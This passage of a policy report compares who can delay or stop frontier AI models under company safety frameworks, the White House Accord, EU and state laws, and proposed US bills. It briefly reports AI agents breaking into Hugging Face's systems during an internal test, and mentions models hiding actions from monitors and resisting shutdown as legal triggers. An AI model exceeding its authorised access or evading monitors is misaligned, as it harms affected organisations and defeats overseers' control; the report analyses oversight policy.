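Experts supported much of this before most developers had published safety frameworks. *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023) reports a survey from April and May 2023, to which 51 of the 92 invited specialists responded (55.4%). The respondents worked at AI companies, universities, non-profit organisations and elsewhere, and rated 50 practices from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). Across the practices, an average of 85.2% agreed that the companies should adopt them, and 4.6% disagreed.

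Most survey respondents supported a board risk committee, a chief risk officer and an internal audit team. None of these was among the five practices with the lowest average scores, which ranged from 0.4 to 0.9. Agreement was stronger for more familiar measures, with 98% supporting risk assessments before release and outside audits of models.

Schuett and colleagues chose respondents for their knowledge of AI safety and governance, so the respondents may have favoured such measures more than other AI researchers would. Some also knew little about corporate risk management, and about a quarter answered "I don't know" when asked about enterprise risk management, which means managing all of a company's risks together. Respondents from AI companies were more supportive on average than those from universities or civil society, which suggests that they did not find the proposed measures especially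 threatening. People can agree more easily that a company should have a risk officer than that the officer should be able to cancel a launch.

Few developers have tried these designs in full. Schuett found no public sign of an internal audit team at a leading AI developer in 2023, and Gomez and colleagues were still discussing how to create one at the end of 2025. The papers give reasons why a protected auditor or an overseeing board should help, but they can't show how often management would get around them or how many good releases they would delay. A developer could partly test these designs before a crisis by planting a false test result in a practice safety case and recording whether the auditors or the board noticed it.

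## What company charters and commitments grant

The published rules of OpenAI and Anthropic leave most final decisions about a model to management, though both companies give some power to people who don't report to the chief executive. Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI have written less about who decides. OpenAI and Anthropic tie stricter duties mainly to what a model can do rather than to how many people use it.

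### OpenAI

Since October 2025, OpenAI's business has been a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose, controlled by the non-profit OpenAI Foundation. The Foundation appoints the company's directors and can remove them. Under terms that Delaware's attorney general published at the time of the restructuring, the Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can require safeguards and can halt a release even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it. The terms don't mention training runs, so it is less clear whether the committee could end one that management wanted to continue.

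Most decisions would not reach that point, because the company's leaders make them on the advice of the internal Safety Advisory Group. According to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, the group may recommend approving a deployment, running more tests or adding stronger protections.

OpenAI's deadline for having safeguards ready depends on the model's capability. A model reaches the High level if it could make existing routes to severe harm more dangerous, and OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before deploying it. A model reaches the Critical level if it could create new routes to severe harm, and OpenAI must also have safeguards during development, even if it never plans to release the model. In *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September 2026, OpenAI placed a model, Astra, at the Critical level for the first time, after concluding that with the right tools and access it could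 find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

In November 2026, OpenAI added that a model must pass a safety review before it moves from research to internal deployment, and another before it goes to customers. But the company wrote only that its determinations "may be reviewed" with the advisory group and overseen by the Foundation's committee. Under that wording, a model could enter internal use without either body examining it. The framework dates from April 2025, and OpenAI was rewriting it in August 2026.

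### Anthropic

Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, the company publishes a Risk Report every three to six months on the dangers of its models and its safeguards against them. The chief executive and an employee called the Responsible Scaling Officer together approve each report and make the final decision on any development or deployment plans that follow from it. The policy contains no procedure for cases where the officer refuses and the chief executive wants to go ahead.

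The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust normally receive the report after this approval. Anthropic set up the Trust, whose members have no financial stake in the company, to choose some, and eventually most, of its directors. A report needs approval from both the board and the Trust only if the case for going ahead depends heavily on the argument that other developers' models already create much of the danger.

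In April 2026, Anthropic gave the Trust the right to demand an outside review of a Risk Report and to approve the reviewers. Otherwise, a review is required only when a report covers a model that crosses Anthropic's threshold for automating AI research and the public version omits important information. Reviewers receive the report within a week after the board and the Trust do, and Anthropic asks them to comment within 30 days. Their comments could therefore arrive 37 days after the board received the report, about a third of the 110 days between major releases. Anthropic says it will try to have future reviews finished before the board and the Trust consider a report.

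The policy covers internal deployment mainly through disclosure. If Anthropic determines that an internal model poses significantly greater risks of sabotage or automated research than the models it has already analysed in public, it has 30 days to publish an analysis. If employees start using a model on 1 March and Anthropic makes this determination on 1 April, it can wait until 1 May to publish, two months after the model's first use.

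Anthropic later also promised an automatic 14-day delay before it uses a newly trained model to research future ones, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. This gives safety staff time for tests without having to persuade anyone to wait. But the chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced the delay in an essay in November 2026, so management could presumably withdraw it without the board's approval. Changes to the policy do require that approval, and the board must consult the Trust about them, but the Trust cannot block them.

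### The earlier promise to pause

Anthropic's first policy, published in September 2023, committed the company to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next danger level, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. Later versions kept a promise not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards, but allowed some delay. Under version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, from May 2025, if the company could not immediately install the required safeguards, it had to reduce the risk to an acceptable level until it could.

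Version 3.0 replaced this promise in February 2026 with narrower ones about "highly capable" models. In the current wording, a model counts as highly capable if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. Models also count if AI's contribution to research has plausibly doubled the pace of AI progress. Anthropic will delay such a model in two situations:

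- It has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a comparable model. The delay lasts until Anthropic can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
- It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can show that catastrophic risk is contained. Anthropic will then delay until its own safeguards are at least as good as theirs.

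If instead Anthropic and a competitor are level, and the competitor has weak safeguards, neither promise applies. Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" pausing in other situations, but the policy doesn't require it to.

Anthropic made the change mainly because it thinks a pause by one company might make the world less safe. If careful developers stopped while others continued, the companies with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful ones could no longer do safety research on the most advanced models. Anthropic acknowledged that this had not yet happened, but considered it likely enough to prepare for. It also found that fixed lists of safeguards for future models were too rigid. The policy now has separate recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic does not promise to follow alone. One is that the most capable models will probably need controls that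 prevent even a chief executive from getting around the rules on their use. Anthropic thinks outside bodies should ideally judge every frontier developer's safety arguments.

The critic thezvi objects in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the new version of the policy broke promises many people had relied on when making important decisions, and describes flexibility as its fundamental design principle. More broadly, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) argue in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* that standards could weaken across the industry if companies measure their risks against those of competitors. Suppose five developers each add two percentage points to the chance of a catastrophe. Each can truthfully say that the other four account for eight of the ten points, so pausing alone would achieve little. If all five accept this argument, nobody pauses and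 the chance stays at 10%.

Anthropic's argument, like the case against relying on release vetoes, is stronger for misuse than for harm its own model might do inside the company. The new delay promises don't treat internal harm separately, however. In return for giving up the general promise, Anthropic requires its board and the Trust to approve any decision that relies heavily on competitors' risks. The chief executive therefore can't make the hardest decisions alone, but the directors and trustees may approve all of them.

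### What the other frameworks promise

In its 2025 framework, Meta promised to stop developing a model that reached the company's critical risk level if it could not reduce the risk. In their frameworks that year, Google DeepMind wrote that it might pause development or deployment in response to a dangerous capability, and xAI wrote that it might temporarily shut down a system in an emergency. Stelling and colleagues found that most frameworks leave it unclear who makes the final decision or holds a veto.

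Their evaluation, first published in December 2025, scores twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria based on risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A company scores 0% on a criterion that its framework does not mention and 100% if it meets the highest standard. Firm promises score higher than phrases such as "we may consider". The researchers weighted the criteria by their own judgment of importance and grouped them into four areas, each worth a quarter of the overall score.

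| | Identifying risks | Analysing risks | Reducing risks | Governance | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 26% | 21% | 41% | 49% | 34% |
| OpenAI | 32% | 28% | 38% | 35% | 33% |
| Meta | 23% | 27% | 20% | 15% | 21% |
| Google DeepMind | 22% | 21% | 27% | 12% | 20% |
| xAI | 22% | 21% | 5% | 16% | 16% |
| Median of all twelve | 16% | 17% | 21% | 20% | 18% |
| Best practice on every criterion | 47% | 39% | 54% | 75% | 54% |

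The last row shows what a company would score if it copied the best-scoring framework on each criterion. The gap between this score and the median is largest for governance, which includes decision-making, audit, board oversight and transparency. Companies could therefore improve a lot by copying one another, without waiting for new research.

Independent checks were especially rare. Seven of the twelve companies scored 0% on internal audit. The median score for having an executive risk officer was also 0%. Only Anthropic described a dedicated officer in detail, which earned it 75%, while Microsoft, Cohere and G42, a technology company in Abu Dhabi, mentioned a related role.

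The results depend partly on weighting the four areas equally. If governance counted for half and the other areas for a sixth each, Anthropic would score about 39% and OpenAI about 34%, widening the gap from one point to about five. Google DeepMind would fall to about 18%. A rating that covers more than the frameworks can also produce a different order. AI Lab Watch, which looks at companies' wider safety practices, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%.

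Anthropic's score is also for version 2.2 of its policy, which predates the change to the pause promise. SaferAI, which produced the evaluation, had helped write the framework of G42, which came third with 24%. The criteria measure whether a company promises a process, so a company could promise an audit, choose an incompetent auditor, and still score well.

### Powers and growth

Putting the same questions to each company shows how much depends on management. The last column describes the 2025 frameworks.

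| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is informed? | The advisory group and the Foundation's committee, though not clearly in every case | The board and the Trust, usually after management has approved the Risk Report | Internal reviewers |
| Who can delay? | Leadership, or the Foundation's committee by requiring safeguards | The chief executive and the responsible officer, and sometimes the board and the Trust by withholding approval | Management |
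| Who can stop a release? | Leadership or the Foundation's committee | The same people who can delay it | Management, with no clear veto for anyone else |
| Who can overrule the decision? | The Foundation's committee can halt a release that leadership approved | The board, while the Trust has influence through its choice of directors | Often unclear |
| Does the power cover internal deployment and training? | Safety reviews cover both, and Critical models need safeguards during development | Risk Reports cover the riskiest internal models, and the delay promises cover development | Meta and Google DeepMind mention halting development |
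| Does any power grow with users, agents or revenue? | No, duties grow with capability | No, but heavy reliance on AI and large-scale autonomous research bring reporting duties | No set number of users, though Google DeepMind considers a deployment's scope |

Of the five, Anthropic comes closest to a trigger based on the amount of deployment. One of its thresholds covers AI systems that people rely on heavily, that have extensive access to sensitive assets, and that could plausibly carry out serious sabotage. Its Risk Reports must also cover any internal model it uses for large-scale, fully autonomous research. Using more agents could therefore require Anthropic to analyse a model and publish the results, but it would not give the Trust or the responsible officer a new veto. The number of users could affect OpenAI's decisions less directly, because the company considers how likely severe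 harm is in the context where it will deploy a model.

Anthropic used to share complete Risk Reports with all employees who had regular clearance. Since July 2026, it has promised to share them with at least 200 employees and to give the others a version with minimal redactions. Anthropic explained that some information is too sensitive to share widely, especially as the company grows. Limiting access may protect secrets, but fewer employees would be able to notice if a public report left out something important. If Anthropic kept to the minimum, 200 people would be 4% of a staff of 5,000 and 2% of a staff of 10,000.

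### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Donald Trump. According to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026), the one-page agreement is voluntary and creates no new regulatory requirements, though Trump called it "morally binding".

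Business Standard's *US AI accord* describes four layers of oversight. The companies agree to have internal controls that monitor their models during training and deployment and prevent them from hacking other systems. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems. An outside auditor or evaluator independently assesses the same controls. An independent committee of the board receives reports from the people who operate the controls and from the auditors, and makes sure the company deals with what they find.

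This would fill some of the gaps that Stelling and colleagues found, but the Accord doesn't give the auditor or the committee a stated power to delay or stop anything. Suppose an auditor reports that a monitor misses one in ten of a model's attempts to reach the internet, and the company plans to release the model three days later. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* quotes wording that requires the committee to "ensure any issues identified are remediated". The committee could read this as a duty to hold the release, or it could let the company fix the monitor afterwards. The Accord also places the same duties on a company with a million users as on one with a billion.

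The Accord doesn't define who may act as an auditor, what makes an auditor independent, or how to handle conflicts of interest. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that a firm might help design a company's controls and then assess them, or agree to leave major risks out of its assessment. Desai's own firm sells AI assessments and could gain from stricter requirements, but these examples show how two companies could both keep the promise while receiving very different scrutiny.

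The signatories plan to meet regularly to agree on standards, which might settle some of these questions. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) warns that such meetings could raise antitrust concerns and notes that plaintiffs have already sued over developers' alleged coordination to slow AI development. The firm also points out that the Accord does not support making the commitments law immediately and states only that this may make sense "over time".

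### From written powers to actual use

A company can keep the same written rules while the people who apply them change. In August 2026, the Financial Times reported that in July OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks. OpenAI disputed this and said the team remained (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). Reading OpenAI's framework could not settle the disagreement, because its text would be the same whether or not the team still existed.

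Companies may also break their promises or revise them once they become inconvenient. Stelling and colleagues report that xAI released its Grok 4 model in July 2025 without a model card (a public summary of a model's tests), although it had committed to sharing evaluation results. The model's cyber abilities exceeded thresholds in a draft of xAI's framework, and the final version, published in August, no longer contained those thresholds. Conversely, a company may have stronger internal checks than it describes in public.

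Anthropic has promised to commission an outside review of whether it followed its main procedures about once a year. The reviewer could confirm that the Trust received a Risk Report on time, but would not judge whether the decision was right. Outsiders would learn more about how strong these powers are from a record of each time an overseer asked for a delay, including when the overseer received the test results and what management did next.

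## What laws and bills let outsiders do

A developer can't rewrite a statute the way it can rewrite its own safety policy. European Union law already lets a regulator make a developer withdraw a model. The American laws written for advanced AI are state laws that mostly require developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. Several proposals in Congress would let federal officials stop a model, but none had become law by early December 2026.

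### Laws already passed

The EU AI Act puts extra duties on general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk". It presumes that a model poses this risk if training it took more than 10²⁵ operations. The European Commission can also designate models below that threshold, partly on the basis of their reach. The Act presumes that a model has a high impact on the European market once at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it, and the Commission may also consider the number of individual users. A model below the training threshold could therefore come under stricter oversight largely because it had become popular.

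The Commission can demand documents, test a model, and require the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall it. It can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a company with a turnover of €20 billion could owe €600 million. These powers took effect in August 2026. Just Security's *The Governance Gap Mythos Exposed* objects that neither the Act nor the guidance on complying with it specifies how far a developer must reduce a risk. The Commission may therefore have trouble proving that a developer's safeguards were inadequate.

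California's Senate Bill 53 took effect in January 2026 and applies to developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. Most of its duties fall on those with more than $500 million in annual revenue, which must publish a safety framework, report serious incidents within 15 days, and regularly send the state a summary of the catastrophic risks from their internal use of models. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, is similar but sets a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents. SB 53 lets California fine a developer for hiding an incident, but, as Just Security points out, neither law lets a regulator halt a deployment or demand particular safeguards.

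Other state measures concern those who check developers. Illinois' SB 315 provides for outside audits. In California, SB 813 covers private organisations that verify AI safety, and AB 1405 covers AI auditors. An audit could expose a weak safeguard, but someone else would still need the authority to act on the finding.

Export law, though written for another purpose, gives the federal government some power to take a model offline. In June 2026, the Commerce Department placed export controls on two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, after researchers at Amazon found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. The controls restricted only foreign nationals, but Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everyone, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026). The department lifted the controls later that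 month. Export law does not set out how dangerous a model must be before officials can stop it, or what the developer must fix.

### Bills that would let officials stop a model

The *AI Kill Switch Act*, a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, would require large developers to keep the technical ability to shut down their models and would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a shutdown. Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced it in July 2026. The bill covers a system only if it took more than $100 million of computing power to develop, the company offers it to others, and the company earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year.

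The Secretary could issue an order only after an incident, such as unintended conduct that killed ten people or did $100 million of damage, or a model hiding its actions from a monitor, even if nobody was hurt. The order would have to be proportionate. The Secretary would also have to consider requiring companies to prepare milder measures, such as slowing a model, disabling one of its abilities or moving customers to an earlier version. These would be valuable when many hospitals or banks depend on the model.

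A company would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider an order, but it would have to obey in the meantime. If the Secretary didn't decide within five days, the request would fail. The company could also challenge the order in a federal appeals court.

Defying an order could cost a developer up to $20 million a day, a penalty that weakens as the company grows. That fine would be nearly 15 times the daily revenue of a developer that earned $500 million a year from a model, but just over a third of the daily revenue of one that earned $20 billion. A penalty set as a share of turnover, like the EU's, grows with the company. The government could also go to court to enforce the order, which would probably matter more than the fine to the largest developers.

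The Kill Switch Act might not have applied to the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, although Lieu and Moran introduced it two days after OpenAI disclosed its role in the attack. The bill excludes incidents during "red-teaming or other structured testing" and covers only systems that a company offers to others. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill Into House Democratic* (2026) points out that the attack began in an internal test and involved an unreleased model. It could be argued that the bill would still have applied, because it defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, and agents that have broken into another company are no longer in one. The attack also involved a GPT model that OpenAI had released. But the bill does not define "other structured testing", so a developer could argue that the exclusion applied.

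The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), another House bill, has a narrower exclusion. Its list of incidents leaves out a model's deception of its developer only when an evaluation was designed to produce that behaviour. The list also includes loss of control over a model, with no similar exception for tests.

The FRONTIER Act, whose main sponsors are Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan, would also let officials act before an incident. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model's development, release or internal use after finding in writing that it presents an imminent catastrophic risk, according to *FRONTIER Act section by section* (2026), from Trahan's office. The Secretary could issue a provisional order on a preliminary finding. PolicyRisk, which summarises bills, reports that provisional orders could lapse after about 45 days and that final orders would generally last up to 90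 days and be renewable.

The bill's routine checks increase with the size of the developer. Large developers would need an annual independent audit. Those with still higher revenue and spending would need continuing assessments by licensed private organisations, according to BillTrack50. Officials' power to issue emergency orders depends on the danger rather than the developer's size.

Anthropic circulated its own draft bill in October 2026. It would let the government block a model only if the model posed a foreseeable and imminent danger of causing more than $1 billion in damage or of killing or severely injuring more than 50 people. The danger would have to come from a cyberattack, a biological weapon or a model evading its developer's controls. Only the Commerce Department could seek to halt the model, and it would have to ask a federal judge to suspend it, according to Business Today's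 *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI*.

Suppose an outside evaluator finds on Monday that a model due for release on Friday would help people make a biological weapon. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Commerce Secretary could issue a provisional order once officials had confirmed enough of the finding. Under Anthropic's draft, the evaluator would have 72 hours to report it. If the report arrived on Thursday, the department would have one day to persuade a judge that the danger was imminent, and the judge might doubt this because the weapon would take months to make. The Kill Switch Act would not permit an order, because the problem had appeared only in a test.

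A judge would give the developer some protection from an official who wanted to block a release for political reasons. The FRONTIER Act instead relies on written findings and time limits, which would be faster but leave the first decision to a cabinet member. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called Anthropic's draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers*.

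### Tests, licences and waiting periods

Emergency powers are useful only if officials learn of the danger in time. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) would therefore require the most capable models to undergo a government evaluation before public release. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), an office in the Commerce Department, would test the model and recommend safeguards, but it could not block the release. The developer would publish the findings and explain how it had responded.

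OpenAI's proposal would also let a developer release a model without penalty if CAISI missed a legal deadline for lack of staff or equipment. If CAISI could complete ten evaluations in three months and developers submitted 15 models, five could be released without a finished evaluation. Growth in the industry would then reduce oversight unless CAISI's budget grew too. OpenAI does propose more funding for CAISI, and would give it new responsibilities only when it was ready for them. OpenAI also wants independent assessors to check highly capable internal deployments periodically, which would cover models that never reach a release test.

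The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticises OpenAI for describing in far more detail how federal law would replace state law than how to set thresholds or choose assessors. Congress could quickly replace state law and leave the evaluation system unfinished.

Representative Pramila Jayapal, a Democrat, has proposed a National AI Charter framework that borrows from bank licensing and is not yet a bill. An AI company worth at least $1 billion would need Congress's approval to operate, and a smaller one would need a charter from a new federal authority. High-risk systems would need federal approval before release, and safety inspectors could order a shutdown, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026).

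The charter would also require each developer to have an independent chief safety officer who reports to the board, and the board would have to include a technical safety specialist, a union representative and a public-interest advocate. Executives would have to certify compliance every quarter under penalty of perjury. Of the proposals here, this one would do the most to make internal oversight a legal duty. But it would also split AI companies from chip and cloud businesses and restrict their use of copyrighted work, so Congress would have to settle several other disputes to pass it whole. The framework also does not define an "AI company".

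A delay by CAISI under OpenAI's plan would expose the public to the risk of an unchecked model, while a delay by officials under Jayapal's would make customers wait for a model that might be harmless. Jayapal's rule is easier to defend for a few very dangerous models than for every weekly update. Just Security supports a power to pause releases of models that cross a preset danger level, but would leave developers free to train and test. That power would not address harm during internal deployment.

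In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei outlines legislation that would require developers to assess a model's risks before training it or using it internally. Independent testers would examine the model, and the government could block it if it was unsafe, according to Common Dreams (2026). Outside evaluators would work inside each company with nearly the same access as employees. Companies would also have to meet safety thresholds before advancing their models further.

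Amodei proposes a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a developer could use a much more capable model to improve future ones. Ekonomist's *Yapay zekada "Hız sınırı" tartışması* reports that an agency could extend the period considerably. The aim is to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems without human involvement. Amodei compares the wait to the control rod that slows a nuclear reaction, according to the Greek news report *Anthropic* (Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος, 2026).

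The same 90-day wait would restrict developers more as they built models faster. If a new model arrived every 110 days, researchers would have 20 days to use the newest one before its successor appeared. If one arrived every 45 days, they would always be working with a model at least two generations old. A developer might try to avoid the wait by splitting a large improvement into several small ones, none of which counted as "much more capable". Somebody would also have to check that staff weren't using the new model early, and an evaluator inside the company could do that better than an agency relying on reports.

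Andrew Yoon of CivAI, an AI safety non-profit, told TechCrunch that the proposed waits were too short and that nothing in the outline would stop AI progress from accelerating dramatically. The calculation above supports part of this objection, because researchers could still use older models, which might already speed up their work a great deal. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project doubt that anyone can judge a model's future dangers reliably enough to decide case by case. A government might then test dangerous models and approve them. This objection applies to every proposal that relies on testing, including OpenAI's and Jayapal's.

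Bullock agrees with much of Amodei's outline but doubts that Anthropic will lobby for it. Common Dreams quotes Bullock's complaint that the only federal bill Anthropic had supported was its own, much weaker October draft. Congress could test Anthropic's intentions by introducing a bill based on the outline.

The table compares the main texts. It leaves out Anthropic's draft and Amodei's outline, which is not detailed enough to set beside a statute.

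| | Status | Trigger | Power over a model | Main time limit | Highest penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | In force | More than 10²⁵ operations, or designation by the Commission | Require its restriction, withdrawal or recall | Developer notifies the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold | 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| California SB 53 | In force | More than 10²⁶ operations, with most duties above $500 million in revenue | None to stop it | Incident reports in 15 days | $1 million per violation |
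| New York RAISE Act | Takes effect January 2027 | Similar to SB 53 | None to stop it | Incident reports in 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Kill Switch Act | Proposed | More than $100 million of computing and at least $500 million in revenue | Order a slowdown or shutdown after an incident | Incident reports in 15 days | $20 million a day |
| FRONTIER Act | Proposed | More than 10²⁶ operations, with duties rising by company size | Suspend training, internal use or release before harm occurs | Provisional orders lapse after about 45 days | Fines |
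| OpenAI's blueprint | Proposed | The most capable models | Test it and recommend safeguards | Release allowed if the test is late | Left to Congress |
| National AI Charter | Proposed | Any AI company, with approval by Congress from $1 billion in value | Refuse its release or order a shutdown | Charter renewed every ten years | Civil penalties |

### What each trigger catches and misses

Two imaginary companies show how much depends on the trigger. The first has 40 employees and $20 million in revenue. It spent $60 million on computing power to train a model using 4 × 10²⁵ operations. The model can find unknown security flaws in well-protected software, but nobody outside the company has used it. The second has $3 billion in revenue and 300 million users, including 50,000 European businesses. Its writing assistant took 5 × 10²⁴ operations to train and cannot do anything especially dangerous.

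| Trigger | Small company, dangerous model | Large company, weak model |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 European business users | Missed | Caught |
| $500 million in revenue | Missed | Caught |
| 10²⁵ operations | Caught | Missed |
| 10²⁶ operations | Missed | Missed |
| $100 million of computing and $500 million in revenue | Missed | Missed |
| A dangerous capability | Caught if somebody tests for it | Missed |

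SB 53's full duties and the Kill Switch Act apply only to developers with both heavy computing and high revenue, which excludes both companies for opposite reasons. Requiring only one of the two would cover the large company, but covering the small one would also take a lower computing threshold. Anthropic's June 2026 framework would solve part of this problem. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), it would cover a developer of very large models whose yearly AI revenue passed $500 million or whose yearly research spending passed $1 billion. This would include a well-funded lab with few customers, but not the developer of a dangerous model that was cheap to build.

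The EU Act could apply to both companies, since a model can qualify through either computing power or reach. But the Act mainly governs models that a developer places on the European market, so the Commission might struggle to apply it to a model that the small company did not release.

Revenue thresholds protect small firms from disproportionate compliance costs. If compliance cost $5 million a year, it would take a quarter of the small company's revenue and less than 0.2% of the large one's, so a law that applied to everyone might mostly prevent small firms from competing. Revenue is also easier to verify than capability. But it is a rough measure of reach, because a free product can have hundreds of millions of users and earn little.

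The Kill Switch Act also lags behind growth because it counts revenue from the previous calendar year. A company that released its first product in January and earned $500 million by June would not be covered until the following January. The Secretary of Homeland Security would have to update the bill's definitions every year and could respond to new capabilities, but several generations of models might appear between updates.

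Of the triggers in the table, only capability is tied directly to the danger. But the small company has little reason to pay for a test that would bring it under regulation. Lawmakers could use a low computing threshold to require a basic capability test, then use the result to decide who may stop the model. Separately, they could require companies whose models have wide reach to report on how those models harm the public. The small company would then face possible limits on internal use, and the large one would have to give a regulator data about how its assistant affected people, without either taking on all the duties designed for the other.

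Even this arrangement would miss a dangerous model trained below the threshold. According to *The FRONTIER Act Explained* (Restrepo, 2026), the act would let officials change its 10²⁶ threshold by rule. That is quicker than passing a new law, but a lower threshold would cover more harmless models and give the agency more work.

### Washington or the states

One of the main disputes in Congress is whether a federal law would add to state powers or replace them. A federal floor sets a minimum and lets states require more. A ceiling also sets a requirement but bars states from exceeding it, which lawyers call preemption. Suppose Congress required incident reports within 15 days while New York still required them within 72 hours. A developer in New York would have to meet the 72-hour deadline under a floor but could take the full 15 days under a ceiling.

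Technology groups argue that differing state rules make compliance too expensive, and OpenAI wants one national standard for frontier safety once a comprehensive federal law is in place. Supporters of a federal floor, which would let states set stricter rules, worry that Congress will pass a weak law that blocks stronger state laws. States have also acted while Congress was divided, and OpenAI itself treats their laws as the basis for a federal one.

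Some proposals have changed how far they would limit state regulation. In June 2026, Obernolte and Trahan published a draft that would have barred states for three years from regulating how companies build AI models, though states could still have regulated their use, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). As introduced in July, the FRONTIER Act would prevent states from adding new obligations on risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reports. On 19 November, Trahan published a summary of a revision that would displace only less protective state laws. Broadband Breakfast reported a week later that the text of the revised bill had not appeared.

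Anthropic's position has changed too. In June, it wanted state laws to survive unless Congress passed something at least as strict as Anthropic's own proposal, according to Quartz (2026). Its October draft would have overridden some state laws. In November, Amodei again wanted states to be largely free to adopt stronger protections.

The dispute over stop power is mostly about the future, because SB 53 and the RAISE Act don't let officials halt a model. A federal ceiling would therefore not take that power away from California or New York, but it could prevent them from shortening deadlines or strengthening audits if federal checks turned out to be weak. A federal floor with an effective power to stop dangerous models would reduce the need for states to create their own, and would keep one state's shutdown order from affecting customers in the other 49.

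### Self-policing and a ban

President Trump has encouraged "self-policing" by the industry, most recently through the voluntary White House Accord, and sees AI as critical to international competition and the stock market. A December 2025 executive order directed the Commerce Department to withhold some broadband funding from states whose AI laws it considered too burdensome. The case for self-policing is that companies understand their models and can act without waiting for Congress. In April 2026, for example, Anthropic chose not to release its Mythos Preview model widely because of the model's ability to find security flaws.

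Just Security draws the opposite lesson from Mythos. No American regulator could have required Anthropic to hold the model back, so the public was relying on the company's judgment, and the next developer might decide differently. The export controls of June 2026 also make self-policing a less accurate description of current policy. The administration intervened when it considered a model dangerous, but without a law from which developers could have known in advance what to expect.

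Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want to ban superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses human intellectual abilities. Their Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would also pause advanced AI development until a federal agency existed to protect the public. According to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), the criteria for superintelligence include the ability to accelerate AI research, enter secured systems without authorisation, and keep running when a person tries to shut it down.

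The ban's scope depends heavily on whether a model must meet one of those criteria or all of them. OpenAI's agents entered Hugging Face's systems without authorisation in July 2026, so a ban based on that ability alone might already cover some models. A ban that covered only models with all of the abilities would apply later, and officials might not discover that a model could resist shutdown until they tried to shut it down.

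The argument for a ban is strongest if tests cannot reliably tell controllable models from uncontrollable ones, as Westover and Sheffield fear. A regulator that decides model by model would then make mistakes it could not correct. Amodei replies that stopping development is neither feasible nor desirable, because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and the world would lose great benefits. A ban in one country would prevent accidents inside the companies it covered but would not bind developers elsewhere.

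Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January 2027, though Trump can still veto their bills. Lieu wants Congress to pass the Kill Switch Act before January, but on 26 November it was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) reported on 4 December that lawmakers had reached no clear consensus on which main ideas to include in a law, or on whether it should override state laws.

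## Measurements of deployment and of the oversight applied to it

Tying oversight to deployment requires measuring how much work AI systems do and how much of that work people check. Several laws and bills use user counts and revenue as triggers, but these measure neither inside a developer, where employees can run many AI agents before a product has any customers. Both are easier to measure for code, because software companies record each change and who approved it.

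### How much work AI systems do

Anthropic reported that its model Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged into its shared codebase in May 2026. In the second quarter of 2026, people at Anthropic merged eight times as much code per day as they did from 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026) uses this figure to estimate how much more research they did.

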